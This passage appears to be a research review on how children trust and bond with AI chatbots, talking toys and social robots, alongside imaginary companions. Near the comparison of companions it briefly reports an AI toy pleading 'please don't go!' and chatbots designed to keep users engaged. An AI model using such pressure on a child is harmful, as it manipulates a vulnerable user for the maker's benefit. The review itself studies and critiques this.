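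The comparison wasn't quite fair to the teacher, because the children picked the device they knew most about, while the teacher was a picture of nobody in particular. This may help explain why Haber and colleagues' results differ from earlier work, mentioned in *Children's learning preferences for platforms and human informants* (Goldstein, Gattei and Calero, 2026), in which four- and five-year-olds preferred to learn facts from a person. Haber and colleagues also report that six-year-olds favoured the teacher more than four-year-olds did, but their confidence intervals are easily wide enough to include no difference.

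Older children's choice of source depends partly on the question. Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025), in *Children’s trust in Google’s ability to answer questions*, asked 164 children aged 7 to 10 whether Google or a person would give the better answer. At every age, children preferred Google for questions about past events, and trust in Google for current events rose with age. The children doubted that either could predict the future, but still preferred Google for those questions. They chose Google mainly because it has access to so much information, which is true but doesn't make a particular answer correct.

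Goldstein and colleagues varied how much children already knew about a topic. They asked 131 fourth- and fifth-graders in the Buenos Aires area, mostly aged 8 to 11, to imagine having three hours to prepare a class presentation on either how earthquakes form, which most knew a little or nothing about, or what a "blicket" is, a made-up word. About 74% of the children's choices were "platforms", which were mostly digital sources such as Google but also included books. The figure was 80% for earthquakes and 67% for blickets, so children were somewhat more inclined to ask a person about something completely new. Fourth- and fifth-graders didn't differ reliably.

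Children who chose a person trusted the answer more (6.1 out of 7 on average) than those who chose a platform (5.1). They also expected to enjoy the learning more. But most children chose platforms, perhaps because a search engine is quick and they had three hours. Each child rated only the source they had chosen, so the figures don't show whether individual children chose a platform despite trusting a person more. Still, they give a reason not to treat frequent use as a measure of trust.

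Of the children who had started with a platform, 73% said they would try a different type of approach, such as asking a person, if they got stuck. This is reassuring only for searches that visibly fail, because a child who gets a fluent wrong answer from a chatbot doesn't feel stuck. Goldstein and colleagues also collected their data between November 2022 and November 2023, before children this age commonly used chatbots.

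Children may also say things they don't believe. *The Quest for Truth* describes an experiment in which some children tested an adult's surprising claim and found it was false. Between 29% and 43% of them, depending on the experimenter, still agreed with the claim afterwards. Some may have agreed to be polite. A child who says she believes Alexa may also be trying to be polite, or may have guessed that the researcher is interested in Alexa.

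### What children think a trustworthy chatbot sounds like

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 young people, from second-graders to 18-year-olds, build their own chatbots. The participants wrote each chatbot's purpose and rules, and set sliders from 1 (low) to 3 (high) for traits such as how confident it should sound and how open it should be about its limits.

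On average, primary-school children set confidence at 2.68, middle-school children at 2.62 and high-school students at 2.29. Average openness settings rose with age, from 2.18 to 2.28 to 2.59. The younger children may think a chatbot that sounds certain is more reliable. If so, they would be favoring the wrong feature, since Ozturk and colleagues cite research in which learners adopted fewer wrong answers when a chatbot expressed uncertainty. But the differences may not be due to age, because the primary-school children attended a summer school, the middle-school children a two-day camp and the high-school students an online course.

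Children aged 10 to 13 made 34 hobby chatbots and designed ten of them to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One child called both of their chatbots "pretty trustworthy, because they both do what they're meant to do pretty well", although one was meant to give wrong answers. Trusting a chatbot because it does what it was meant to do makes sense if you built it yourself, but is risky with a bought companion, because the child may not know what its maker meant it to do.

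The slider settings record something the children did, but they show how children want a chatbot to sound, not whether a child would believe it.

### What children do when a chatbot is wrong

Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Trust It... or Check It?*, built a biology game for 12 children aged 8 to 10 and recorded whether they checked an AI partner's suggestions as they played. The child read a card of facts and made a first judgement, and then the AI offered a partly wrong suggestion. The game prompted the child to accept the suggestion, question it or look for evidence. In the 11 usable sessions, one child accepted it, three looked for evidence, five questioned it and two made no choice.

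This is a good rate of checking, but the game made checking easy. It showed the child the relevant facts, paused at the error and gave an on-screen option to doubt the AI. A talking toy normally does none of these things. Of the five children who questioned the AI, three identified what was wrong with the idea, one pointed to evidence from the game and one just disagreed.

Liu and colleagues also varied the AI partner's manner. All four children with a friendly, encouraging partner questioned it, while those with a plainer one were more likely to look for evidence. The groups are much too small to show that friendliness made children more willing to argue, and their reported sizes (four, five and two) don't match the planned four in each.

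*If My Toy Could Talk* (Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger record of behaviour, from a two-week workshop in which 76 children aged 7 to 9 created talking versions of their own toys on a computer. The children came from the same summer programme as the youngest group in Ozturk's study, so the two papers are not independent. Logs exist for 68 of the children, who sent 2,539 messages. About 61% of the messages tested the toy in some way, and 60 of the children tested what it knew, with questions such as "What is the largest dinosaur?"

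At least 19 of the 68 children told the toy something false to see whether it would agree. One child claimed that the Very Hungry Caterpillar ate two pears on Wednesday (in the book it is Tuesday). The toy corrected this, and the child later repeated the claim.

Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes in which the toy's behaviour clashed with what a child evidently expected. In 36 of them, the toy forgot or contradicted something about itself or the conversation, such as its own name. Only seven concerned facts or the caterpillar story. The child corrected the toy in all seven, and then tested it again in six.

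The children most readily noticed the toy's errors about things they had decided themselves, such as the name a child had given her toy. An error counted only if there was evidence of what the child expected, so the low number of factual clashes doesn't show that the toys made few factual errors. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many errors went unnoticed, which is the figure needed to calculate the gap between how accurate the toys were and how accurate they seemed to the children.

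### Whether children can learn to check

Seeing some obvious mistakes may help children judge answers they cannot easily check. In *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims*, children who had seen detectable errors checked new claims more carefully. The study suggests that giving children only accurate information may weaken their natural scepticism.

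That creates a problem for toy makers. Suppose the maker of the companion in the illustration fixes only the five errors per 100 answers that the child notices. True accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, and the accuracy she experiences rises from 95% to 100%. The gap is still 15 points, but she no longer has any reason to check the answers.

Xiao and colleagues' workshop included a lesson called "AI Mistake Detectives", in which the software planted errors in some of the toys' answers, such as changing three apples to five. The children compared the answers with *The Very Hungry Caterpillar*, which they had just read. The book gave them an independent source that they knew to be right, which children lack at home. They checked and retested during the workshop, but without a comparison group it is unclear how much the lesson added to their existing habit of testing the toy.

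Ozturk and colleagues surveyed their 39 older participants before and after the course. Scores for awareness of "hallucinations", the false but fluent statements that chatbots produce, rose in both age groups. However, participants rated themselves on statements such as "I know how to check if a chatbot's answer is true", and again there was no comparison group.

The course may also have taught a mistaken lesson. One middle-schooler told a chatbot to always double-check its information, and decided that this had worked because the words "double check" then appeared in its displayed reasoning. But those words don't show that the chatbot checked anything. And because the software planted errors only while a child's instructions were vague or incoherent, almost any clear rule might have stopped the errors.

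Neuroscience News' *Kids Outsmart AI in Puzzle Game That Builds Critical Thinking* describes a game that uses visual puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, so children can check a chatbot's answers without needing facts they haven't learned. They can see that its solution is wrong, or that its explanation makes no sense even when the solution is right. The game depends on puzzles that chatbots still fail, and these become harder to find as the models improve. Children who see a chatbot fail a pattern puzzle may also still believe what a toy tells them about octopuses.

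Warnings are easier to give than lessons, but they seem to work better with older children than with younger ones. In *Children's ability to edit their memories when learning about the environment*, children read two websites, one of them unreliable. Just before a memory test, researchers warned some children to ignore what they had read on the unreliable site. The warning helped children aged 10 to 12 more than those aged 7 to 9, and only the warned older children did better than chance at telling the two sites' information apart. Occasional reminders from a companion that it can make mistakes may therefore do very little for five-year-olds, though the study included no children that young.

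*Trust issues*, a study of how adolescents judge online sources, discusses earlier research in which children could point out most of the errors on a web page when prompted, but didn't treat them as a reason to reject it. They may have needed a reminder to focus on accuracy.

The three chatbot projects (Liu's, Ozturk's and Xiao's) show that children can question a chatbot when an adult or a game prompts them to. None of the projects followed up with the children later, and there is no evidence yet that the habit lasts or carries over to a companion the child is fond of.

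## Imaginary companions and who supplies the friend's words

Long before there were chatbots, children made up friends that talked back. An imaginary companion is an invisible friend, or an object given a personality, with which a child keeps up a pretend relationship. Axios' *AI companions* (2025) reports that Aura, which sells online safety software to families, has called AI "the new imaginary friend". Aura used the phrase in a report with alarming figures about violent chats, but the comparison could equally be comforting, since psychologists now regard imaginary companions as common and healthy.

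### How common imaginary companions are

Marjorie Taylor, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, has interviewed hundreds of children and parents about imaginary companions. Taylor and Mottweiler (2008) report in *Imaginary Companions* that about 65% of children have had one by the age of seven. If only invisible friends count, and not stuffed animals or dolls, the figure is 37%.

The 65% figure comes from *The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children* (2004), for which Taylor and her colleagues went back to 100 children three years after first studying them as preschoolers. The figure includes imaginary friends the children no longer had. Fox News reported that 28% of the preschoolers and 31% of the school-age children had a companion when the researchers asked, so starting school doesn't seem to make children give up imaginary companions.

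Parents often don't know about these friends, so researchers ask the children too. Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson (1993), in *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions*, interviewed 27 children aged about four, 12 of whom had an imaginary companion. The parents of three of those 12 had said their child had no such friend. The children readily described their companions, including their hair colour, and then used a Snoopy toy phone to invite them to the lab. According to the children, one friend took eight minutes to arrive because she was coming from across town, and another brought an imaginary father.

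The 15 children without imaginary companions had to phone a real friend and pretend that the friend had come. Many said nobody had answered, and two refused to pretend. Five more children, who had imaginary companions, also phoned a real friend and pretended eagerly. The difference therefore seems to lie in the children rather than in the kind of friend they phoned.

### Invisible friends and toys that need looking after

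Children tend to treat an invisible friend as an equal and a toy as someone to look after. *Biological, Psychological, and Social Properties Children and Adults Attribute to Virtual Agents* (Aguiar, 2016) reviews research in which mothers described these relationships to the psychologist Tracy Gleason and her colleagues. When a child had given a toy a personality, 80% of mothers described the child as caring for a less capable friend. When the friend was invisible, only 57% described a relationship between equals.

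Gleason also found that four-year-olds were more likely to say they looked after an imaginary companion than a best friend. The difference came mainly from children whose companion was a toy. In a later study, Gleason and Hohmann had four- and five-year-olds rate how much company, affection and support they got from different friends. Imaginary companions scored about the same as classmates who returned the child's friendship, and higher than classmates who didn't. These relationships felt mutual to the children even though they had invented both sides.

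Children may also turn to toys when they are short of playmates. In *Did Children Interact With Their Personified Objects During the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Yamaguchi and Moriguchi (2022) asked 560 caregivers of children aged two to nine about September 2019 and April 2020. The odds that a child had a personified toy were about twice as high during the pandemic (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 3.00), but invisible friends did not become more common.

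An AI toy resembles the companions that children look after, and the two children who put Gremmy to bed treated it that way. But an AI toy also answers questions, and a teddy bear that a child looks after doesn't normally know more than the child does.

### Whether children know the friend is pretend

Taylor and her colleagues looked for signs of confusion in their interviews with 86 children who had invisible friends. They found none in 83 cases. One child seemed to think the friend was real, and two were unclear. Taylor and Mottweiler add that in about 40% of their interviews, children brought up the pretence without being asked. A five-year-old boy said, "I just made him up in my head."

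The interviews may make children look a little more certain that their friends are pretend than they really are. In the 1993 study, the interviewer explained that pretend friends are make-believe before asking whether the child had one. A child who believed her friend was real might then say no. The youngest child in that study said no, but the parent had already mentioned someone called Bla-Bla. When the interviewer asked about Bla-Bla by name, the child replied, "Bla-Bla is my friend." This may have been a misunderstanding, and the question's wording can't explain why so many other children volunteered that their friends were made up.

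Strong feelings don't show that a child has confused pretend with reality either. Taylor and Mottweiler compare a child who gets caught up in pretend play to an adult who cries at a film. But Taylor and colleagues describe an experiment by Paul Harris in which children pretended there was a monster in a box and were then nervous about what was inside. Children may find it harder to keep in mind that something is pretend when it frightens them.

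Many imaginary companions are also badly behaved. They argue, refuse to share, talk too loudly and turn up when they like. One child complained, "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair." Aguiar reports that researchers consider this independence normal, and not a sign that the child has lost track of what is real. Adults, too, can make up everything a character says and still feel that the character has a will of its own. Rosbach (2025), in *New book from Ecampus researcher explores the psychology of imaginary friends*, mentions novelists whose characters argue with them about the plot.

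### What imaginary companions do for children

Taylor and Mottweiler report that children with imaginary companions tend to be less shy and more outgoing than other children, contrary to the stereotype that they are shy and lonely. These children also tend to do better at theory of mind, the understanding that other people have thoughts and beliefs of their own. *The Relation between Individual Differences in Fantasy and Theory of Mind* tested this in 152 three- and four-year-olds, with tasks such as working out what someone with a false belief will think. Taylor's group revisited the same children three years later, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence.

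The causation behind this correlation could easily run the other way. A child who is good at imagining other minds will find it easier to invent a companion, and a sociable child may enjoy the extra company. Firstborn and only children are also more likely to have imaginary companions. They may get more conversation with adults, which could improve their social understanding whether or not they have one.

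Aguiar describes a study that followed a different group of 152 children, who were 12 and at risk of later problems. The 9% who still had an imaginary companion had more behaviour problems and were less accepted by their peers. But by the end of high school they were doing better than the rest, with more diplomas and fewer arrests. That 9% is only about 14 children, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference.

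The best evidence that a companion can help comes from a trial with stuffed dogs, which Aguiar also describes. Avi Sadeh and colleagues worked with children aged two to seven who had been living in a temporary camp during the 2006 war between Israel and Lebanon. Many slept badly, startled easily and clung to their parents. The researchers randomly assigned families to receive either standard advice for parents or a "Huggy Puppy", a stuffed dog they described to the child as far from home, upset and in need of care. The child's job was to play with it, hug it and sleep with it at night.

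After three weeks, the children with a toy puppy had fewer and milder symptoms of stress, and a later trial with older children found the same. Random assignment makes it likely that the intervention caused the improvement, but it doesn't show which part mattered (the soft toy, the story or the job of looking after someone). These children also had not invented a companion of their own accord. Those who grew more attached to the puppy had fewer symptoms, but calmer children may find it easier to get attached, so this correlation doesn't show that attachment reduced the symptoms.

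Gleason's 2017 review, *The psychological significance of play with imaginary companions in early childhood*, proposes that imaginary companions let children rehearse arguments, negotiations and strong feelings without any risk. Gleason says only that they "might" help, and points out that an imaginary companion can't give the immediate feedback a real playmate does.

Researchers also disagree about whether pretend play in general helps children develop. *Understanding Parents' Complex Views of AI for Children's Pretend Play* (Oh, Namvarpour and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 34 studies that linked pretend play to social competence, and a controlled experiment in which dramatic pretend games improved four-year-olds' emotional self-control. But the psychologist Angeline Lillard and her colleagues doubted that the evidence shows pretend play causing broad gains in development. How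 children pretend, and with whom, may matter more than how much they do it.

### Bonds with characters on a screen

A scriptwriter supplies a cartoon character's words, and every child hears the same ones. Children can still become very fond of the character. Sandra Calvert, a psychologist at Georgetown University, and Bradley Bond surveyed parents of children aged six months to eight years about their child's favourite character. According to Digital Wellness Lab's *How Teens Navigate Sex, Relationships, and Social Media*, they found three parts to the bond: how much comfort and security the child feels with it, how far the child treats it as a person, and how real it seems.

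Calvert's group later found the same three parts in children's bonds with voice assistants. Georgetown University's *Recently Completed Surveys* summarises this study, whose main analysis covered 58 children aged 3 to 10. Children who talked to the assistant more tended to have a closer bond with it, and the link seemed to run in both directions. The researchers call the first part "attachment", but in a looser sense than Bowlby's, since they measured it with a questionnaire for parents.

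In *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters*, Calvert, Putnam and colleagues report three studies in which 217 children, aged nearly five on average, played a maths game with a character that responded to them. Children who felt closer to the character, and who talked to it more about the maths, answered more quickly and accurately. Closeness may have helped them learn, but children who find sums easy may also enjoy the game more and so warm to the character. If closeness does help children learn, it would presumably also make them more likely to learn a character's mistakes.

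Researchers disagree about whether to call a bond with a machine that replies "parasocial". The sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956 to explain why audiences felt they knew people on television. They defined the interaction as "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, argues that none of this fits conversational agents. An agent's reply depends on what the person has just said, both shape the conversation, and many agents adapt to the person over time. Banks considers this enough to make the relationship reciprocal, whether or not the machine intends anything.

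That definition of reciprocity doesn't require the other party to care about the child, so a vending machine that takes a coin and drops a can would also meet it. Banks replies that we can't see into any other mind, and that people have real social relationships with dogs. But most people have much better reasons to think a dog minds being left alone than to think a chatbot does. Banks also argues that people who are close to a chatbot know perfectly well it is a machine, but that claim would need separate evidence for four-year-olds.

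### Imaginary companions and AI companions compared

| | Imaginary companion | AI companion |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes its lines? | The child | A language model, following the company's instructions |
| Who can end the game? | The child | The child, a parent, the company or the software |
| Can it supply new facts? | No, only what the child knows or invents | Yes, along with new errors |
| Does it remember independently? | No | Often, through stored notes |
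| Does a third party have an interest in it? | Usually not | Yes, the company that sells it |

Even a child who designs an AI character doesn't write its lines. The seven- to nine-year-olds in the toy workshop chose their toys' jobs, personalities and rules, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the model may add traits the child never asked for or fail to keep the ones she chose. The children mostly designed kind, supportive toys, and when a toy didn't behave as expected, few children went back to change its settings. When an imaginary friend puts yogurt in a child's hair, the child has invented that misbehavior as part of her story, but a toy that forgets its own name interrupts the story.

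The 10 US parents whom Oh and colleagues interviewed thought an AI that plays characters might help children who find it hard to join in role play, but worried that it would take over and leave children with less to imagine. They were responding to a concept and two storyboards, so their answers show only what parents expect. The worry is still reasonable, because a child can play a role by following somebody else's lead, without making anything up.

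Children drop imaginary companions when they are done with them, and nobody else can remove them, though some companions come and go against the child's wishes. When Taylor and colleagues interviewed children again after about seven months, one child said that a friend called Tompy had been "defective" and was now dead. An AI companion, by contrast, can stop at a bad moment, as a toy called Gabbo did when it broke off pretend play, or ask the child to stay, as a Miko did when it said "please don't go!"

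An imaginary companion can know things only within the child's story. Aguiar mentions research in which blind children invented friends who could see, find hidden objects and read the mail. The friend could not actually tell the child what a letter said, whereas a chatbot with a camera can. This makes an AI companion far more useful, but it also means the AI can give a child a false belief, such as that an octopus has two hearts. An imaginary companion could only agree with a mistake she already believed. Trust calibration therefore matters for AI companions and hardly at all for invisible friends.

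The child also supplies an imaginary friend's memory. Between the two interviews, Bla-Bla's hair changed from purple to white and Mr. Ghost aged from nine to 15. One child no longer remembered a companion called Shedog. An imaginary friend forgets whatever the child forgets, but a company may keep a conversation long after the child has lost interest in the toy. Children also tell imaginary companions about family troubles, and Taylor and Mottweiler note that the children know these secrets are safe. Oh and colleagues warn that children may not realise other people could get access to what they say to an internet-connected toy.

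Nobody earns anything when a child spends another hour with an invisible friend. A company that sells an ordinary teddy bear has usually been paid before the child starts playing. Aguiar, who has since studied adults' relationships with chatbots, told Rosbach that an imaginary friend comes only from its inventor's thoughts and experiences, while chatbots respond in ways designed to keep people on the app. The claim about chatbots is more obviously true of apps that charge for time or subscriptions than of a toy sold for a single price.

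### Whether AI is the new imaginary friend

An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) calls AI companions a natural extension of imaginary friends, fandom and parasocial relationships. The piece is about teenagers, but there is a good argument for applying its claim to younger children too. Children pretend with almost anything, and Taylor and Mottweiler have met some who made friends of their own fingers or the leaves on a tree. Children nearly always know they are pretending, even when the friend seems to have a mind of its own.

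Children can also keep pretending when someone else supplies the words. Parents often put on voices for teddy bears. In the Huggy Puppy trial, adults made up the puppy's sad story, and the children still seemed to benefit. On this view, a talking toy is another prop for pretend play, and a child who calls it her friend means the same thing she would mean if she said it of a stuffed rabbit.

Children's certainty about imaginary companions seems to depend on having made them up. A child who says "I just made him up in my head" has an excellent reason to think her friend isn't real, but she can't say this about a chatbot. She has to work out what kind of thing is answering her, and it may tell her that it has feelings. The finding that 83 of 86 children showed no confusion about invisible friends is therefore weak evidence that they would be equally clear about a talking toy. Severson and Carlson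 (2010) raised this problem before the current toys existed, asking whether children treat such technologies *as* alive or only *as if* they were alive. They also considered whether children might put them in a new category.

Children also play differently with something that responds. In an experiment with 80 preschoolers, the children brought a stuffed dog to life themselves more often than they did Sony's robotic dog AIBO, and they tried more often to get a response from AIBO. If imaginary companions help children by making them invent what another person would think and say, a toy that does the inventing could take away some of the benefit. But the toy could also offer the feedback that Gleason says imaginary companions lack, though feedback from a partner that is always patient and available may not prepare a child for dealing with other children.

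A parent who does the teddy's voice also differs from a company that does it, because the parent knows the child, can see when she is tired, and has no reason to prolong the game beyond what is good for her. The puppy's sad story came from researchers who were trying to reduce children's stress, and after hearing it the children continued the pretend play on their own.

Aguiar's experiments suggest that children don't automatically prefer a friend that responds. She told 48 preschoolers things that a child in a video had supposedly said about a dog, and asked whether the child meant a stuffed dog or a virtual one. The preschoolers linked comfort, protection and love more with the stuffed dog. In a small pilot study, 30 children aged five to eight also rated a doll higher than a virtual child for love, companionship and sharing secrets. The doll did nothing, so the children were free to imagine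 that it loved them back.

Those results are from 2016 or earlier, when virtual characters could say very little, and a stuffed dog can be hugged. An AI toy can be both soft and talkative, so the children in these studies never had to choose between a silent stuffed animal and one that talks. Researchers could learn a lot by watching what a child does when a talking toy is switched off. If she continues the conversation by doing both voices, she is treating the toy much like any other stuffed animal. She was relying on the software to supply her friend's part if she instead puts the toy down and waits for someone to charge it.

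## Children living with social robots for weeks and months

A child who calls a robot her friend after half an hour may have forgotten about it a month later. People respond strongly to a new device, and the response fades as they get used to it, which researchers call the novelty effect. Much of the research on children and robots relies on a single session, so it can't separate what children think of a robot from their excitement at meeting one. Some research teams have therefore left robots with children, or brought the robots back week after week, to see which responses last.

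### Eight weeks with a Cozmo

In autumn 2019, a Dutch team gave a robot called Cozmo to several hundred families with a child aged eight or nine. Cozmo looks like a small bulldozer with a screen for a face. It can look happy or angry, play games, and prompt children to feed it and give it attention. Children can also program it. It makes speech-like sounds but cannot hold a conversation.

The children answered six rounds of questions. In the first, 570 children watched a 26-second video of Cozmo, before they knew they might get one. The second came after they had played with the robot at home for 30 minutes, and the other four followed about two weeks apart. After the first half hour, nobody told the children to play with Cozmo, and the robot recorded when they did. 400 children took part in at least one round after the robot arrived, though some analyses cover fewer.

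At the start, 82% of the children said they would be interested in using Cozmo at home, according to the University of Amsterdam's (2022) account of Chiara de Jong's doctoral research. Their interest depended on whether they thought it would be fun and on what their parents and friends would think, but not on how useful or easy to use it seemed.

*Children's Acceptance of a Domestic Social Robot* (2024), which covers 321 of the children, found that acceptance dropped most sharply after two to four weeks. De Jong's thesis, *Children and social robots* (2022), reports that slightly under 30% used Cozmo consistently for all eight weeks. Most of the others stopped using it or used it on and off.

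The strongest reasons for not using Cozmo were competition from other toys and a lack of motivation to play with it. According to the University of Amsterdam, the decline didn't seem to come from the novelty wearing off or from the robot falling short of expectations. But these explanations are hard to tell apart. A new toy is more appealing than old ones partly because it is new, and a nine-year-old who has got used to it may say she would rather play with something else.

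The drop in enthusiasm after the novelty fades may also be temporary. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* (2016) found that people's ratings of a household robot fell at first but rose again after longer use, perhaps because people come to like what is familiar. A study that ends after a month could therefore measure enthusiasm at its lowest point. There was no such recovery with Cozmo within eight weeks.

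### Whether children still thought Cozmo had a mind

Children's beliefs about Cozmo faded much less than their interest in playing with it. Kühne, Peter and colleagues (2024) followed 342 of the children to see how far they anthropomorphised the robot. In each round, the children rated four statements from 1 ("does not apply at all") to 5 ("applies completely"):

- Cozmo does what it wants to do.
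- Cozmo can be happy and angry.
- Cozmo knows that it is a robot.
- Cozmo can think for itself.

A statistical model then sorted the children into two groups by how their answers changed. The table gives the average for all the children and the model's estimate for each group.

| When the children answered | All 342 children | Higher group (266) | Lower group (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the video only | 2.88 | 3.10 | 2.14 |
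| After the first 30 minutes | 3.42 | 3.63 | 2.71 |
| About 2 weeks later | 3.43 | 3.66 | 2.61 |
| About 4 weeks later | 3.28 | 3.57 | 2.25 |
| About 6 weeks later | 3.24 | 3.57 | 2.12 |
| About 8 weeks later | 3.22 | 3.55 | 2.10 |

Playing with Cozmo for half an hour raised both groups' scores by about half a point. The smaller group lost this increase within about a month, but the larger group kept most of it to the end.

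The larger group, 78% of the children, went on seeing a fair amount of mind in Cozmo, while fewer than 30% of the panel used it consistently. Unless the slightly different samples distort the comparison, at least 48% must have gone on seeing that much mind in a robot they played with only on and off, or not at all. A child who stops playing with a robot has therefore not necessarily decided that it was only a machine.

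Kühne and colleagues found no sign that lonely children are the most likely to treat a robot as a person, which is a common worry. Children whose parents reported problems with other children were no more likely to be in the higher group, though the researchers point out that such children may still have close relationships at home. Children who had more often seen real robots on television, online or in print were more likely to be in the higher group. Each extra point on a five-point scale of exposure multiplied the odds by about 1.7.

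The scores are somewhat rough. In the first two rounds with the robot, children's answers to the four statements were not very consistent with one another, possibly because the children were still deciding what they thought. The statement "Cozmo knows that it is a robot" is also an odd measure of anthropomorphism, since a child might agree just because she knows that Cozmo is a robot.

Children's feeling that a robot is good company may be largely separate from their belief that it is alive. Kühne and colleagues describe a study by Michaelis and Mutlu in which 12 children aged 10 to 12 had a reading robot at home for two weeks. The number who saw it as a companion rose from 7 to 10, while the number who described it as aware or alive fell from 12 to 8.

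In *Robots as social companions*, Sharan, Peter and colleagues (2025) tested whether children in the Cozmo panel who saw the robot as a companion later felt more social presence, the sense of being with someone and not just using a device. In a simple analysis of all 400 children, companionship predicted later social presence about half the time, while social presence generally didn't predict later companionship.

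That analysis mixes lasting differences between children, some of whom may give every robot high ratings, with changes within each child. A second analysis separated the two and tested whether a child who found Cozmo better company than she usually did would feel more social presence two weeks later. There was no consistent pattern. The panel therefore gives little support to the idea that companionship and a sense of presence strengthen each other over time, at least with a robot that can't talk.

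This limitation applies to all the Cozmo results. A companion that chats might hold children's interest for longer, since it can always say something new. But children might also lose interest sooner if they expect a talking toy to understand them and it doesn't.

### What the questionnaires mean by closeness and trust

The same Dutch group developed the questionnaires that several studies of children and robots now use. van Straten, Kühne and colleagues (2020), in *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation*, tested three short scales on 87 children aged 7 to 11, who answered questions about a Nao robot. The closeness scale has five statements, such as "Nao is a friend" and "I feel comfortable around Nao". Children answer by choosing one of five bars of increasing height. The researchers avoided smiley faces, which might have hinted that one answer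 was nicer than another.

Van Straten and colleagues define trust as the belief that someone is kind and honest, and their trust scale includes items such as "I feel that Nao is trustworthy". The scale therefore measures trust in a robot's goodwill, whereas the experiments with misnamed objects test trust in its knowledge. A child's score on the scale doesn't show whether the child trusts the robot's answers too much.

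CORDIS's *Future friends*, an EU summary of the project behind the scales and the Cozmo panel, reports that children can trust a robot less and feel less friendship with it when it is open about being a machine. The project's studies involved more than 1,600 children aged eight and nine. Trust here means belief in the robot's kindness and honesty, so a drop in trust may just mean that children have understood the robot better.

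Most five-year-olds can't fill in a questionnaire, so Kory Westlund, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring Young Children's Long-Term Relationships with Social Robots*, designed four other measures:

- The child looks at pairs of circles that overlap more and more, and points to the pair that best shows her relationship with the robot. She does the same for her best friend, a parent, a pet or favourite toy, and a bad guy from a film.
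- An interviewer asks how the robot would feel or act, for instance if another child were mean to it.
- The child describes her best friend and the robot to a puppet that wants to learn about people and robots.
- The robot confides something, such as being bad at singing, and researchers count how much the child confides in return.

Forty-four children, mostly five and six years old, had seven sessions with a storytelling robot called Tega. After the first session, they tended to think that Tega would be sad if it had no friends (an average of 1.73 on a scale from 0 to 2), and this had barely changed after the last (1.71). Two children said that Tega wouldn't help a child in need, because it had no legs. When the interviewer asked further, they decided that it would help if it didn't have to move.

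All these tools measure friendship rather than attachment. The third Dutch scale comes closest to measuring attachment, with the item "If I were in trouble, I could count on Nao". But a child has to imagine being in trouble to answer it, and children may be no better than adults at predicting what they would do in that situation.

### A robot that remembers

Cozmo's owners mostly lost interest within a month, and a robot with a memory might have held their interest longer. Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks (2022) tested this idea in *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* with 46 Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged 8 to 10. Over two months, each child had five conversations of about 15 minutes with a robot called Hero.

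Hero talked without a human operator but followed a script. Three professional writers had planned the conversations like a television series. In the main story, Hero trained for the Robot Olympics with the child's help, and in the last episode it revealed that it had won a silver medal. Between instalments, Hero chatted about things like food and animals.

The robot's memory was a database that held the child's favourite animal, food, colour and sport, her decisions in the story, the topics she and the robot had covered, and a "secret handshake" they had made up. Google's software recognised the speech, so the researchers entered the child's name themselves to avoid sending it to Google. They also kept the conversation to subjects that weren't sensitive.

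From the second session on, 24 of the children talked to a version of Hero that used these records. The other 22 had conversations of the same length with a version that did not.

| | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | Child's name and the secret handshake | No name, and a wave |
| Small talk | "I know you like sheep" | "I learned about dogs" |
| Looking back | "Last time you mentioned ice cream" | "I saw someone eat pizza" |
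| Choice of topics | Some matched to the child's interests | Random |
| Story decisions | Affected later sessions | Affected only that session |

The differences came to about one a minute in total. All 24 children in the memory group finished the study. Two in the other group dropped out after three sessions, saying they would rather focus on their schoolwork, which left 20 in that group.

After the fifth session, the children whose robot had a memory were more eager to continue. Their median score was 4.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 in the other group, down from 4.6 at the start. This result is encouraging but tentative, because the main test of whether the two groups changed differently over the five sessions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the clear difference comes from a follow-up comparison of the last session. However, leaving out two children who had lost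 interest probably made the robot without memory look better than it was.

The evidence on closeness is firmer. The two groups felt about equally close to Hero after the first and third sessions. By the fifth, closeness had dropped by more than half a point in both groups, but less in the memory group, which ended at 3.95 compared with 3.41 in the other group. Ligthart and colleagues suggest that the children may at first have rated the friendship they imagined having with Hero, and later the one they actually had.

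The children also smiled more at the remembering robot. The secret handshake made 44% of them smile, and the ordinary wave 14%. Some of that difference may have little to do with memory, because a dance move you invented yourself is funnier than a wave. But a remark about something the child had said earlier made 36% smile, compared with 6% for a generic remark.

Memory made no measurable difference to how much children told the robot about themselves. Children in both groups mostly gave short, factual answers. This slightly eases the privacy concern that a robot could get children to reveal more just by remembering what they had said. But Hero only asked children to explain things like why chilli was their favourite pizza topping, so the study provides little evidence about toys that ask about fears or family.

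It is also unclear how much of the effect was due to memory itself. The remembering robot talked more about things the child liked, so it may have been better company for that reason alone. To separate these explanations, the study could have included a third group whose robot was told each child's interests by a parent and never mentioned earlier conversations.

The results may not apply to younger children either. Ligthart and colleagues cite an earlier study in which children aged seven to ten reacted more positively to a robot with a memory, while those aged four to six reacted more positively to one without. Many AI toys are made for children aged four to six.

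### Rapport, copying and new words

A child's feelings towards a robot might also affect how much she learns from it. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning*, studied this in 17 children aged four to six at two preschools near Boston. Over about two months, each child had eight sessions of 10 to 15 minutes with Green, a furry green dragon robot. Green told a story using pictures on a tablet and then invited the child to tell one. A hidden operator chose when the robot spoke and which recorded lines it used.

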